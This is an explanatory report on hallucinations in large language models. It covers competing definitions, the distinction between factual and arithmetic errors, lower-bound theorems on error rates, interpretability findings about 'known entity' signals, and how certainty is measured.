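# Factual and arithmetic hallucinations in generative AI, and the confidence with which they are stated

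## How a language model answers a question, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all run on such models. A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as true, such as a claim about a court case that never took place or the wrong result of a calculation. Hallucinations usually sound as confident as correct answers, but it is harder to establish whether the models are equally confident by any measure.

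In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told the model to reply with only the day and month, and only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three answers were false, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several models from 2025 to add two random numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer. In one common error, the model seems to have lined up one of the numbers in the wrong columns. The paper illustrates this with a constructed example, 555555 + 123456. The correct sum is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5679006.

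One reply is "03-07" and the other is "5679006". Neither includes a hedge such as "probably", partly because both prompts asked for a bare answer, which left little room for one. The birthday prompt did allow the model not to give a date, but it gave one in all three attempts.

### From question to answer

Before a model can process a question, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short groups of digits. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, DEEPSEEK becomes D, EEP, SEE and K. OpenAI's GPT-5 splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 555555 becomes two tokens, while Google's Gemma 3 makes each digit a separate token.

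The model's parameters, billions of numbers that training has set, turn the tokens so far into a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

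For a famous birthday, a model can put nearly all of its probability on one date. Einstein's appears in so many texts that models seldom get it wrong. A model with no information about a birthday would spread its probability evenly, about 1/365 on each date, but the software would still pick one. Einstein's 14-03 and the invented 15-06 appear in the same five-character format, and the software doesn't show their probabilities unless someone requests them.

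Sampling means picking tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which is how one question can get three different dates. Operators can set a low "temperature" to favour the most likely tokens, or use greedy decoding, which always takes the top one. Greedy decoding would have made DeepSeek-V3 repeat a single date, but that date would have been no better founded. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) compared the replies of small open models across many variants of the same questions. With sampling on, replies from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B matched word for word only 34% of the time, but were classified as the same kind of success or failure 85% of the time.

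The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The formula does not take into account whether the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the same research as the Kalai paper, points out that the training text has no true or false labels, only examples of fluent language.

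Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its parameters without looking anything up. Nobody can read it directly from the parameters as a list. Kim and colleagues note that when a model fails to produce a fact, an outsider cannot tell whether the parameters lack the fact or hold it in a form that the question did not bring out.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but is a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it further with example answers, human ratings of its replies and automatic scores. One aim is often to reduce hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues report that post-training does reduce some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The finished assistant still generates text one token at a time.

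The same paper describes a system that would never hallucinate. It joins a database of questions and answers to a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Separate parts of the system would look up and calculate answers, so an engineer could easily print which part had produced each reply. A language model outputs tokens with probabilities whether the question asks for the chemical symbol for gold, Kalai's birthday or the sum of 555555 and 123456. The computation inside the model may well differ from one question to the next, but nothing in the procedure requires the text to show whether the model recalled the answer or calculated it.

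Many current models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer, which helps with some errors much more than others. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first, spelled the word out letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1. Spelling the word out helps because the model receives it as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as eight separate letters. But the model generates these steps by the same process as any other text, so any of them can be wrong. Adding steps also cannot supply a fact, such as a person's birthday, that is neither stored in the model's parameters nor implied by the question.

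A model can also use tools to get material from outside. It writes a search query or a short program, other software runs it, and the result is added to the text the model continues from. Search is the obvious remedy for the birthday, and code for the sum. Among the systems that Bie and colleagues tested, only Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution avoided the sharp fall in accuracy on long numbers, because it usually ran a short Python script. It still made some errors, when it did not call the tool or when it miscopied the result. Kalai and colleagues add that search may not help with miscalculations. A reader who sees only the final number cannot tell whether a script computed it.

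### What the definitions include

Reference works commonly define an AI hallucination as a response containing false or misleading information that the system presents as fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm." The dictionary definition doesn't mention confidence. "Presents as fact" comes closer, but a system can present a claim as fact and still be tentative about it.

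The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the term "confabulation" to "hallucination". The generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists confabulation among the risks and defines it as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content". The term also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts something earlier in the same exchange. The definition includes confidence because NIST is concerned with the harm that follows when people believe false content, often due to its confident tone. NIST gives the example of a wrong summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong treatment.

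Kalai and colleagues write that "a hallucination is a plausible falsehood". In their mathematics, they divide all plausible texts into valid texts and errors, and any that contain at least one falsehood are hallucinations. "I don't know" counts as valid. The division does not depend on how sure a text sounds.

Yet the same authors vary their wording. The first sentence of their paper uses the phrase "overconfident, plausible falsehoods". The OpenAI post defines the term twice, once with "confidently" and once without. In the *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the abstract has "confident, plausible falsehoods", but the formal analysis still leaves confidence out. They say that they side-step the "definitional tangles" and analyse errors abstractly, which is reasonable for a theorem about error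 rates but less helpful to someone who wants to know whether hallucinations are confident.

Suppose DeepSeek-V3 had written "Possibly 3 July, but I am not sure." This would not be a confabulation under NIST's definition, because it is not stated confidently. It could still be a hallucination under the dictionary's definition, since the date is wrong and a reader might believe it. Kalai and colleagues sort answers into correct, incorrect and "I don't know", and concede that these categories are incomplete.

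If a hallucination is defined as a confident error, the claim that hallucinations are confident is true by definition. A researcher who collects only confident errors cannot use them to find out how often errors are stated with confidence.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless want confidence in, and their reasons are good ones. Modern models are so fluent that almost everything they write is plausible on the surface, so plausibility no longer separates anything. An error without a hedge also gives the reader no cue to check it, which makes it the more dangerous sort. They call a response confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. That is a test of wording only. A date that the model had given a probability of 1/365 would pass it, so long as the model printed the date bare. (The other things that "confident" can mean, such as the probability itself, need separate measures.)

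A drawback of their definition is that the hallucination rate depends heavily on whether the prompt invites the model to admit uncertainty. When they added an instruction inviting the same models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, on the same questions, the share of wrongly answered questions that they classed as expressed uncertainty, and so no longer as hallucination, rose from 2% to 32%.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers from five leading conferences, all with "hallucination" in the title, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

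"Plausible" is also hard to define, as the wrong sum shows. 5679006 has seven digits, but a number below 600,000 and one below 200,000 cannot add up to that much. Anyone who stops to look will see the error, but hardly anyone would see a similar one in the sum of two sixty-digit numbers. "Plausible" here can only mean that the answer has the right form and gives a reader no reason to check it.

In this report, a hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as true, rather than as fiction or a joke. The definition includes both firmly worded and hedged statements, so it leaves open whether hallucinations are confident. The birthday and the sum both qualify, and hedged versions of them would too.

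### The dispute over the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a vivid perceptual experience without an external stimulus. A text model that returns a wrong date has not perceived anything, and even Kalai and colleagues, who use the word in their title, say that the error differs fundamentally from the human experience. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which proposes a questionnaire for users, discusses the philosophical objection that misperception implies an attempt to represent the world correctly, whereas the model is indifferent to truth. Some philosophers would instead use the word "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech without regard to whether it is true.

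The computer scientist Mary Shaw argues that the word "hallucination" not only treats software as a person but also makes plain errors look like quirks. Her argument seems strongest for arithmetic, because people would call a pocket calculator broken if it returned 5679006 for the sum above.

Critics have proposed replacements for "hallucination". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Mills and Angell suggest "AI mirage", which attributes the illusion to the person looking at the machine rather than to the machine. In a study that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication". But that word implies someone who fabricates, and NIST records that commenters found it as anthropomorphic as "hallucination". NIST's own choice, "confabulation", has the same problem, since it comes from the study of patients with brain damage who fill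 gaps in memory with false accounts.

The clinical origin of "confabulation" also makes the word too narrow, which is why Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term. Strictly, confabulation occurs when the relevant knowledge is missing or inaccessible. That fits the invented birthday well but not the sum, because both numbers were in the prompt and the rule for adding them is taught in school.

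People also keep using the word "hallucination" out of habit. The Cambridge Dictionary made "hallucinate" its word of the year for 2023, and *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* mentions the choice as a sign of how prominent the idea had become in public discussion of AI. NIST chose the term "confabulation" but still has to explain that the colloquial name is "hallucinations".

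## Telling factual errors from calculation errors

The invented birthday and the misaligned sum are both hallucinations. They have separate names here mainly because a search would have fixed the first and a calculator the second. A factual hallucination is a false claim about the world that comes from missing, wrong or badly recalled knowledge. An arithmetic hallucination is a wrong result of a calculation whose inputs and method were available to the model. This division is a practical one, and most researchers who classify hallucinations divide them differently.

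### Where the main classifications put a wrong sum

The oldest distinction comes from work on programs that summarise or rewrite a text. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source text, while an extrinsic one adds something that a reader cannot verify from it. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary stating that the agency rejected the vaccine would contain an intrinsic hallucination, and one adding a price that the article never mentioned would contain an extrinsic one.

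A wrong sum is hard to classify under this scheme. If a model answers "555555 + 123456" with 5679006, it contradicts nothing stated in the prompt, yet the prompt fully determines the right answer. The error is intrinsic only if the source is taken to include everything that follows from it, not just what it states.

Chatbots often answer questions without any source text, so the distinction needed revising. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023) proposed a division that many later papers adopted. Factuality hallucinations are claims that conflict with facts about the world or that nobody can verify. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions, text the user supplied, or the rest of the model's answer.

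In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2x = 8 but then concludes that x = 3. They call this a "logical inconsistency" and file it under faithfulness, because the last line conflicts with the line before it. Yet the mistake is in the arithmetic, since 8 divided by 2 is 4. The label also depends on the model having written out its steps. If it had written only "x = 3", there would be no earlier line to conflict with, and the same mistake would have to go in another category, perhaps factuality.

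Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, do have a "calculation error" category. They classify mistakes in the individual steps of written mathematical solutions, and they keep the intrinsic and extrinsic headings. The intrinsic types are conflicts with the user's information, the user's instructions and earlier steps. The extrinsic types are calculation error, factual inconsistency (a claim that contradicts known facts) and fabrication (a claim that nobody can verify). They count a miscalculation as extrinsic because checking it takes outside information or a tool, whereas Huang and colleagues treat 8 ÷ 2 = 3 as a conflict inside the answer.

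Experiments by Li, Luo and Du offer some support for treating calculation errors and factual errors separately. They had a language model insert errors of a chosen type into correct solutions, then compared how well small detectors, each trained on one type of error, and general chat models (GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) with carefully written prompts could find them. The small detectors were better at finding calculation errors, while the chat models were better at finding factual inconsistencies and fabrications. The researchers attribute this mainly to the chat models' greater size and wider knowledge. Errors inserted on request may be tidier than those models make on their own, so the result is suggestive at most.

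The classifications published in 2025 mostly returned to broader categories. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines eleven types of hallucination but has no type for calculation errors, even though its data include school mathematics problems. The closest type, "contradiction within output content", also covers flawed reasoning. Cossio's categories include incorrect facts, "temporal disorientation" and ethical violations, but there is no category for miscalculation.

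Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, use three kinds: factual hallucinations, faithfulness hallucinations and logical inconsistencies. They also give a formal definition. For a question q, let F(q) be the set of acceptable answers. A model's response is a hallucination whenever

LLM(q) ∉ F(q)

For the sum, F(q) contains only 679011, so 5679006 and every other wrong total are hallucinations. As its authors concede, the definition compares the form of answers rather than their meaning, so "679,011" would also count as a hallucination unless F(q) included that spelling. They also describe a "procedural hallucination", in which every statement is true but the model reached it by flawed reasoning. On that view, even a correct sum could be a hallucination, which stretches the word beyond a "false or unsupported statement".

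The formal definition that Cossio reports from earlier work also covers arithmetic errors. It counts any mismatch between a model's output and the output of a computable function, meaning one that a program could calculate, and addition is a clear example. The formal definitions therefore include wrong sums, while most of the lists of types have no obvious place for them.

### Which repair would have worked

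In practice, it is easier to classify an error by asking what would have corrected the answer. The error was factual if giving the model the right fact, and changing nothing else, would have made the answer correct. It was arithmetic if the model already had the right inputs and only needed to calculate correctly with them.

The "right fact" has to be something that can't be worked out from the question, such as Kalai's birthday. The total 679011 doesn't count, because anyone can work it out from the question with pencil and paper. If it did count, the test would be useless, since telling the model the total would repair the sum as well.

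A wrong number can be a factual error rather than an arithmetic one. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of answers about European heart-disease guidelines. In 25 of the 59 audit entries where experts confirmed a hallucination, the mistake was a wrong numeric threshold. Replacing the threshold with the guideline's figure would correct such an answer, so these are factual errors.

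Albert Einstein was born in 1879 and died in 1955, aged 76. If a model says he died at 66, it may have made either a factual or an arithmetic error. If it used 1889 as his birth year and subtracted correctly, the error is factual, because the right year would have given the right age. If it used 1879 but subtracted incorrectly, the error is arithmetic. A reader who sees only "66" cannot tell which happened.

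Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction among factual errors. A "factual recall error" is a single wrong fact, and a "factual inference error" is a confused or incomplete account, such as one that mixes up two periods or reverses cause and effect. Their detector often labeled one as the other, and more often missed the error altogether. Its F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms on a scale where 100 is perfect, were about 36 for recall errors and 27 for inference errors. Xu and colleagues attribute this poor performance mainly to the detector's lack of background knowledge, but the Einstein example suggests that some cases would be hard to separate even with that knowledge.

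A model might write that a town has 48,000 residents and that 15% of them, or 7,200, are over 65. If it made up the 48,000, the answer is a factual hallucination. The multiplication is right, so checking it with a calculator would not reveal the error.

If a model answers 54 when asked for 7 × 8, the error is arithmetic under the repair test, because the correct answer, 56, can be worked out from the question alone by adding seven eights. This holds even if the model recalled the wrong number, which sounds like a factual error. Children learn this product by heart, and a model may have stored it much as it stores the capital of France, so faulty recall may well be the cause. Finding out what happened inside the model takes a different kind of evidence from the repair test.

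DeepSeek-V3's wrong count of the Ds in DEEPSEEK is a borderline case between a factual error and a calculation error. The person asking can see every letter in the question, but the model receives tokens rather than letters, so it first has to recall how each token is spelled. That spelling is a kind of fact, and supplying it may be enough to correct the answer. Still, it seems more natural to call this a calculation error, because the question as typed determines the count.

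In tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes used a script to calculate the right total and then miscopied it. The model had all the facts and the calculation was correct, so neither repair applies. The older classifications handle this case better. The answer contradicts text the model already had, so it is an intrinsic hallucination, or a faithfulness hallucination in the later terms.

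**A model can set up a word problem wrongly but compute it correctly.** If a shirt costs $80 after a 20% discount and a model is asked for the original price, it may add 20% to $80 and get $96. The right answer is $100, because $80 is 80% of the original price. The question contained everything the model needed, so this is an arithmetic error in a broad sense if "the right calculation" includes choosing what to calculate. It would not be a calculation error by the definition in *FG-PRM*, because 80 × 1.2 is 96. "Reasoning error" is probably the clearest name for it.

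### Whether a wrong sum is a hallucination at all

There is a reasonable case for calling a wrong birthday a hallucination and a wrong sum an ordinary error of the kind software has always made. On this view, a hallucination involves invented content, and a wrong sum has none, because the user supplied the numbers and addition is a real operation. Hallucinations are also troublesome because readers cannot detect them from the text alone, whereas anyone can check a sum from the question.

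As people use the word, a hallucination does not have to be invented. The dictionary definition and that of Kalai and colleagues require only a plausible falsehood. In the cardiology audit, two thirds of the confirmed hallucinations were wrong thresholds or misstatements of how strongly the guideline recommends something, and only about 10% were fabricated attributions. A definition that required invention would exclude most of what those experts confirmed. This is evidence about usage, though, and a critic could reply that the usage is too loose.

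A wrong sum also arguably invents something, since the number 5679006 was not in the prompt and the model produced it. The false birthday wrongly joins a real person to a real day of the year, much as the wrong sum joins two real numbers to a total that isn't theirs. The critic still has a fairly good point about how the two errors differ. Someone who knows about the shifted column can reconstruct how 5679006 follows from the inputs, while nothing in the question leads to 15 June.

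An arithmetic error can be checked from the question alone, but that doesn't rule it out as a hallucination. Intrinsic hallucinations, one of the two oldest recognised kinds, can all be checked against the source text. For example, a reader with the Ebola article can see that a summary has reversed the decision, and researchers have counted such errors as hallucinations from the start.

The critic's strongest argument is probably that factual and calculation errors have different causes and remedies. Someone who uses "hallucination" only for filling a gap in knowledge, the strict meaning of "confabulation", can consistently exclude arithmetic. But different remedies are also a good reason to name two types of hallucination, and a wrong sum that a model presents as true is a hallucination under the broad definition adopted at the start.

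Medical researchers differ on the related question of whether faulty reasoning counts as hallucination. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* divides medical hallucinations into seven categories, including "faulty healthcare/medical reasoning chains". Other medical error schemes list hallucination and poor causal reasoning as separate problems. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, reviewed 21 sources and found no consensus on what the term covers. Some researchers emphasise fabricated content, others factual errors, faulty reasoning or false citations. Heydari and Alavi point out that this makes it hard to compare studies or estimate how common hallucinations are. A model that recalls facts well but calculates poorly could have a low hallucination rate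 in one study and a high one in another for the same answers.

### Sorting by knowledge and certainty

*HACK* ("hallucinations along certainty and knowledge axes"; Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) starts from the model instead of the answer. It sorts hallucinations into four groups, based on whether the model has the knowledge to answer correctly and how certain it is of its wrong answer.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
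|---|---|---|
| **The model has the knowledge** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **The model lacks the knowledge** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

"Uninformed guess" includes cases where a model has learned a popular error and so gives a false answer with high certainty. A possible example is the belief that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb, which Huang and colleagues use for a related purpose. Simhi and colleagues worry most about "certainty misalignment", because the model gives a wrong answer with high certainty even though it can produce the right one.

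Certainty here means a score calculated from the model, such as the probability it gives to its answer, and a threshold separates high from low. The score does not measure how confident the wording sounds, so some of the labels can mislead. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which suggests that it had low certainty about each. Its answers would then probably count as "informed hedging", although none of them contained a hedge.

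To find out what a model knows, Simhi and colleagues asked three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B) thousands of trivia questions. They collected six answers to each question, one by greedy decoding and five by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a model as knowing the answer if it was right all six times and as not knowing it if it was wrong all six times, and they excluded the 3% to 5% of questions with mixed results. They then asked the known questions again with different prompts, some of which simply told the model to be truthful, and the models got a minority of them wrong. Llama, for instance, had correctly given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but now answered the Arctic fox.

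Six wrong answers do not prove that a model lacks a fact, so Simhi and colleagues checked their sorting with a technique called steering. They averaged the model's internal activity over correct answers and over hallucinated ones, then added a multiple of the difference to its activity while it answered. Steering supplies no new facts about the question, so it should help mainly when the model already knows the answer. On one of the two question sets, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors where the model was judged to know the answer, depending on the model and prompt, and 5% to 7% of the others. The gap supports the sorting, but only roughly, because most errors of both kinds remained.

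The experiments included no arithmetic, and the idea of knowledge is harder to apply there. A model that adds 555555 and 123456 correctly six times out of six would count as "having the knowledge", although it has probably never stored that total. If it failed all six times to add two random hundred-digit numbers, it would count as lacking the knowledge, even though the prompt contained every digit and the model had seen the rule for carrying in training. For sums, the six-answer test measures whether the model can reliably do the calculation. The distinction between factual and arithmetic errors therefore doesn't match either axis of HACK, and an arithmetic hallucination could in principle belong in any of the four cells.

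### Reasoning errors in medicine

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports that physicians traced 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. For example, a model might misidentify what caused a symptom or place a test before the event that prompted it.

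The study also used Med-HALT, an existing test that separates memory questions from reasoning questions, a division close to the one between facts and calculations. In some memory questions, the model must give the title of a medical paper from its database number, which it can do only by recall. In one of the reasoning tests, it must notice that none of the offered answers is correct. Neither part tests arithmetic, and most of the errors in the physicians' audit do not involve it either. Deciding which illness caused which symptom, for example, takes no subtraction, unlike working out how many months passed between two hospital visits. The figure is therefore evidence that many errors are not failures of recall, but it does not show how many are miscalculations.

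There are also reasons to treat the percentages with caution. The physicians worked from 20 published case reports, and seven annotators marked the models' answers. Their agreement about the type of hallucination averaged 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kim, Jeong and colleagues call that moderate, but it seems low. In one case, GPT-4o put a patient's history in order. One annotator objected that it left out a stomach operation from six years earlier, another that it overlooked the timing of two visits to the doctor, and a third that it attached findings to the wrong visit. Annotators who notice different errors in the same answer will struggle to agree on what caused them, and they can see only the text, not how the model came to write it.

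The choice of task also affects the share of errors that physicians attribute to reasoning. The models were given the case report, so the only facts they could lack were general medical ones, and that alone would tend to raise the share. An earlier version of the paper had a different emphasis. It found that the models hallucinated least when proposing a diagnosis and did worse at putting events in order and interpreting laboratory results. Kim, Jeong and colleagues concluded then that models were relatively good at diagnostic inference and weaker at extracting facts and times from the record. An event in the wrong place on a timeline can count as a failure to reason about time or to read the record accurately, and the size of the "reasoning" share depends on which the annotator chooses.

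## How a model comes to state a false fact

Some of the false facts a model states, such as popular misconceptions, come from its training text. But a model trained only on true statements would still produce false ones, because some facts follow no pattern it could learn.

### Facts without a pattern

English spelling follows rules that recur across billions of sentences, so a model can spell correctly in a sentence nobody has written before. But a person's name, country and profession reveal almost nothing about the day of the year they were born, so learning a million other people's birthdays doesn't help a model predict theirs.

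In an illustration by Kalai and colleagues, "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" is true and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" is false. The two sentences have the same form, so a reader without outside information cannot tell which is true. By contrast, anyone who reads English can see that "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is misspelled.

Patterns help a model produce the right kind of answer. The same researchers asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek and Llama gave other titles, from Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007. The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2001. GPT-4o got the university right, and all three titles would suit a dissertation in the field, but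 nobody could work out the exact title from patterns like these.

Kalai and colleagues make the argument precise by comparing writing with a yes-or-no test. Half the statements in the test are true ones from the training distribution and half are random errors, and a classifier has to label each as valid or not. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

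error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid responses and δ is a measure of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. On a birthday that the model has never seen, the classifier can do no better than a coin toss, so its error rate is one half and the first term is 1. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is only about 0.005. If δ is close to zero, the model must get nearly all such birthdays wrong.

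### Facts seen only once

Turning this into an overall error rate requires an estimate of how often a question will concern a fact absent from the training text. Nobody can count the absent facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often they will come up, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new.

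Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of the people appear in only one statement. If someone removes a statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the corpus doesn't give that person's birthday. A new statement drawn from the same source should have about the same chance of concerning someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus.

Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. For N training examples, they prove that with at least 99% probability

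error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For the corpus above, with δ at zero, the floor is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. The third term matters more in smaller samples. With the same singleton rate, the floor is only about 8% for one million statements, and for 10,000 the formula gives a negative number, which sets no useful floor. The paper also describes an algorithm whose error rate on the large corpus would be at most about 20.1%, so the 18% floor is close to the best that a calibrated model can do.

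The errors that the theorem shows to be unavoidable are on facts the model has never seen. The facts it has seen exactly once only help estimate how common those unseen facts are, and the theorem holds even if the model remembers every fact it saw once perfectly. Real models probably also forget many of these facts, which would add to the errors.

The theorem assumes that every training statement is true, that each fact can be written in only one way, that each right answer is random and independent of the others, and that questions come in the same proportions as in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. That seems right for the first two, but failures of the other two could raise or lower the error rate. People who mostly ask about celebrities would see fewer errors than the floor suggests, and people who ask about their neighbours would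 see far more. Many facts are also less arbitrary than birthdays. A model that has never seen a small town's official language can usually guess it from the country.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, where the model only generates statements, with no questions to answer and no option to abstain. *Innovation* (2026) restates that result and adds new lower bounds. If true statements are rare among the possible ones, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate roughly equal to the "missing mass", the total probability of the statements absent from its training corpus. Kalai and Vempala also allowed some unseen statements to be likelier than others, within a fixed factor. But the margin of error grows with the size of the corpus, so for a large enough corpus the result guarantees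 nothing without a further assumption about how probable the individual facts are.

### How abstention escapes the floor

A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a false fact. The theorem allows for this through δ, which takes the responses to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E| and compares how often they occur in the model's output and in the training distribution.

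Suppose the training text almost never contains "I don't know", and a model gives the right birthday for the 80% of questions whose answers it has seen and "I don't know" for the other 20%. This model makes no errors, but its δ is 0.2, because it gives all of its responses with high probability and those responses make up only 80% of the training distribution. Subtracting 20 percentage points from the floor of 18% gives a negative number, which is consistent with an error rate of zero.

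Pretraining discourages a model from answering "I don't know", because it penalises that prediction where the text has a date. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is above zero, scaling the probabilities of all the high-probability responses by some common factor would reduce the penalty. Training that can make this adjustment should therefore end with a small δ and the errors that follow from it.

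"Why Language Models Hallucinate" says that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, with some loss of calibration. This is difficult because most tests give no credit for abstaining, and because the model needs some internal signal that separates the facts it has from the facts it lacks.

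### The "known entity" signal

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They split the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name, and traced which features raised or lowered the probability of a given next token.

When they gave the model the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, it wrote "Pickleball". It had no information about anyone of that name, but a sport was the likely continuation. When a user asked the same model, acting as an assistant, which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. The researchers reconstructed the difference as follows:

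1. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features. This seems to happen whatever the question is, so the model's default is to decline.
2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. Features related to sport still favour naming a sport, but the push towards declining is stronger.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

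To test this account, the researchers changed the features directly. When they switched on the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features for the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

The signal can also misfire without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name had activated some of the same "known" features as Jordan's, but more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

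The model recognised Karpathy but lacked the fact. Training text usually contains more facts about famous people, so familiarity is a reasonable guide to whether a model can answer, but it is a poor guide to whether the model has any particular fact. Once the "can't answer" features are off, the model goes back to predicting a likely continuation. A well-known paper in Karpathy's field is a good guess, as a sport was for Batkin.

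Kalai's birthday could be a similar case, because his name appears on many research papers but his birthday presumably appears on few pages. This is speculation, since DeepSeek-V3 is a different model and nobody seems to have traced its three answers.

Javier Ferrando and colleagues had earlier reached a related result using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features. They found features that represent known and unknown entities, and showed that these affect whether a model treats a question as one it can answer. Together, the two findings make it more likely that the signal is real.

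The Anthropic account comes from a few questions put to one model, and the researchers often had to push features far beyond their normal activity to change the answer. Switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers concluded that they had captured only part of the mechanism.

### Errors on facts a model can recall

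Models also give wrong answers about facts they have learned. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which a model could answer a question correctly but gave a wrong answer under a different prompt and assigned that answer high certainty. They tested seven open models on questions from the standard collections TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each with and without training to follow instructions, and Gemma 2 27B.

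The researchers used the same six-answer test as the HACK study to pick out questions that a model could answer, then asked those questions again in one of two settings. In the "child" setting, the user writes like a child asking for help with a big school project. In the "Alice-Bob" setting, two students take a hard test in which Alice asks the questions and Bob tries his best to answer. The "Alice-Bob" prompt also contains a few deliberate spelling mistakes.

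They measured certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the first token of the answer
- the gap between that probability and the probability of the runner-up
- semantic entropy, which groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread

An answer counted as certain if it scored above a threshold, which was chosen to best separate right answers above it from wrong answers below it.

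Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the certainty threshold, depending on the model, setting and measure. In the child setting, about 20% of the basic Mistral model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more. For the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or more. The larger Gemma model's wrong answers had about the same certainty as the smaller one's, and in some cases slightly higher.

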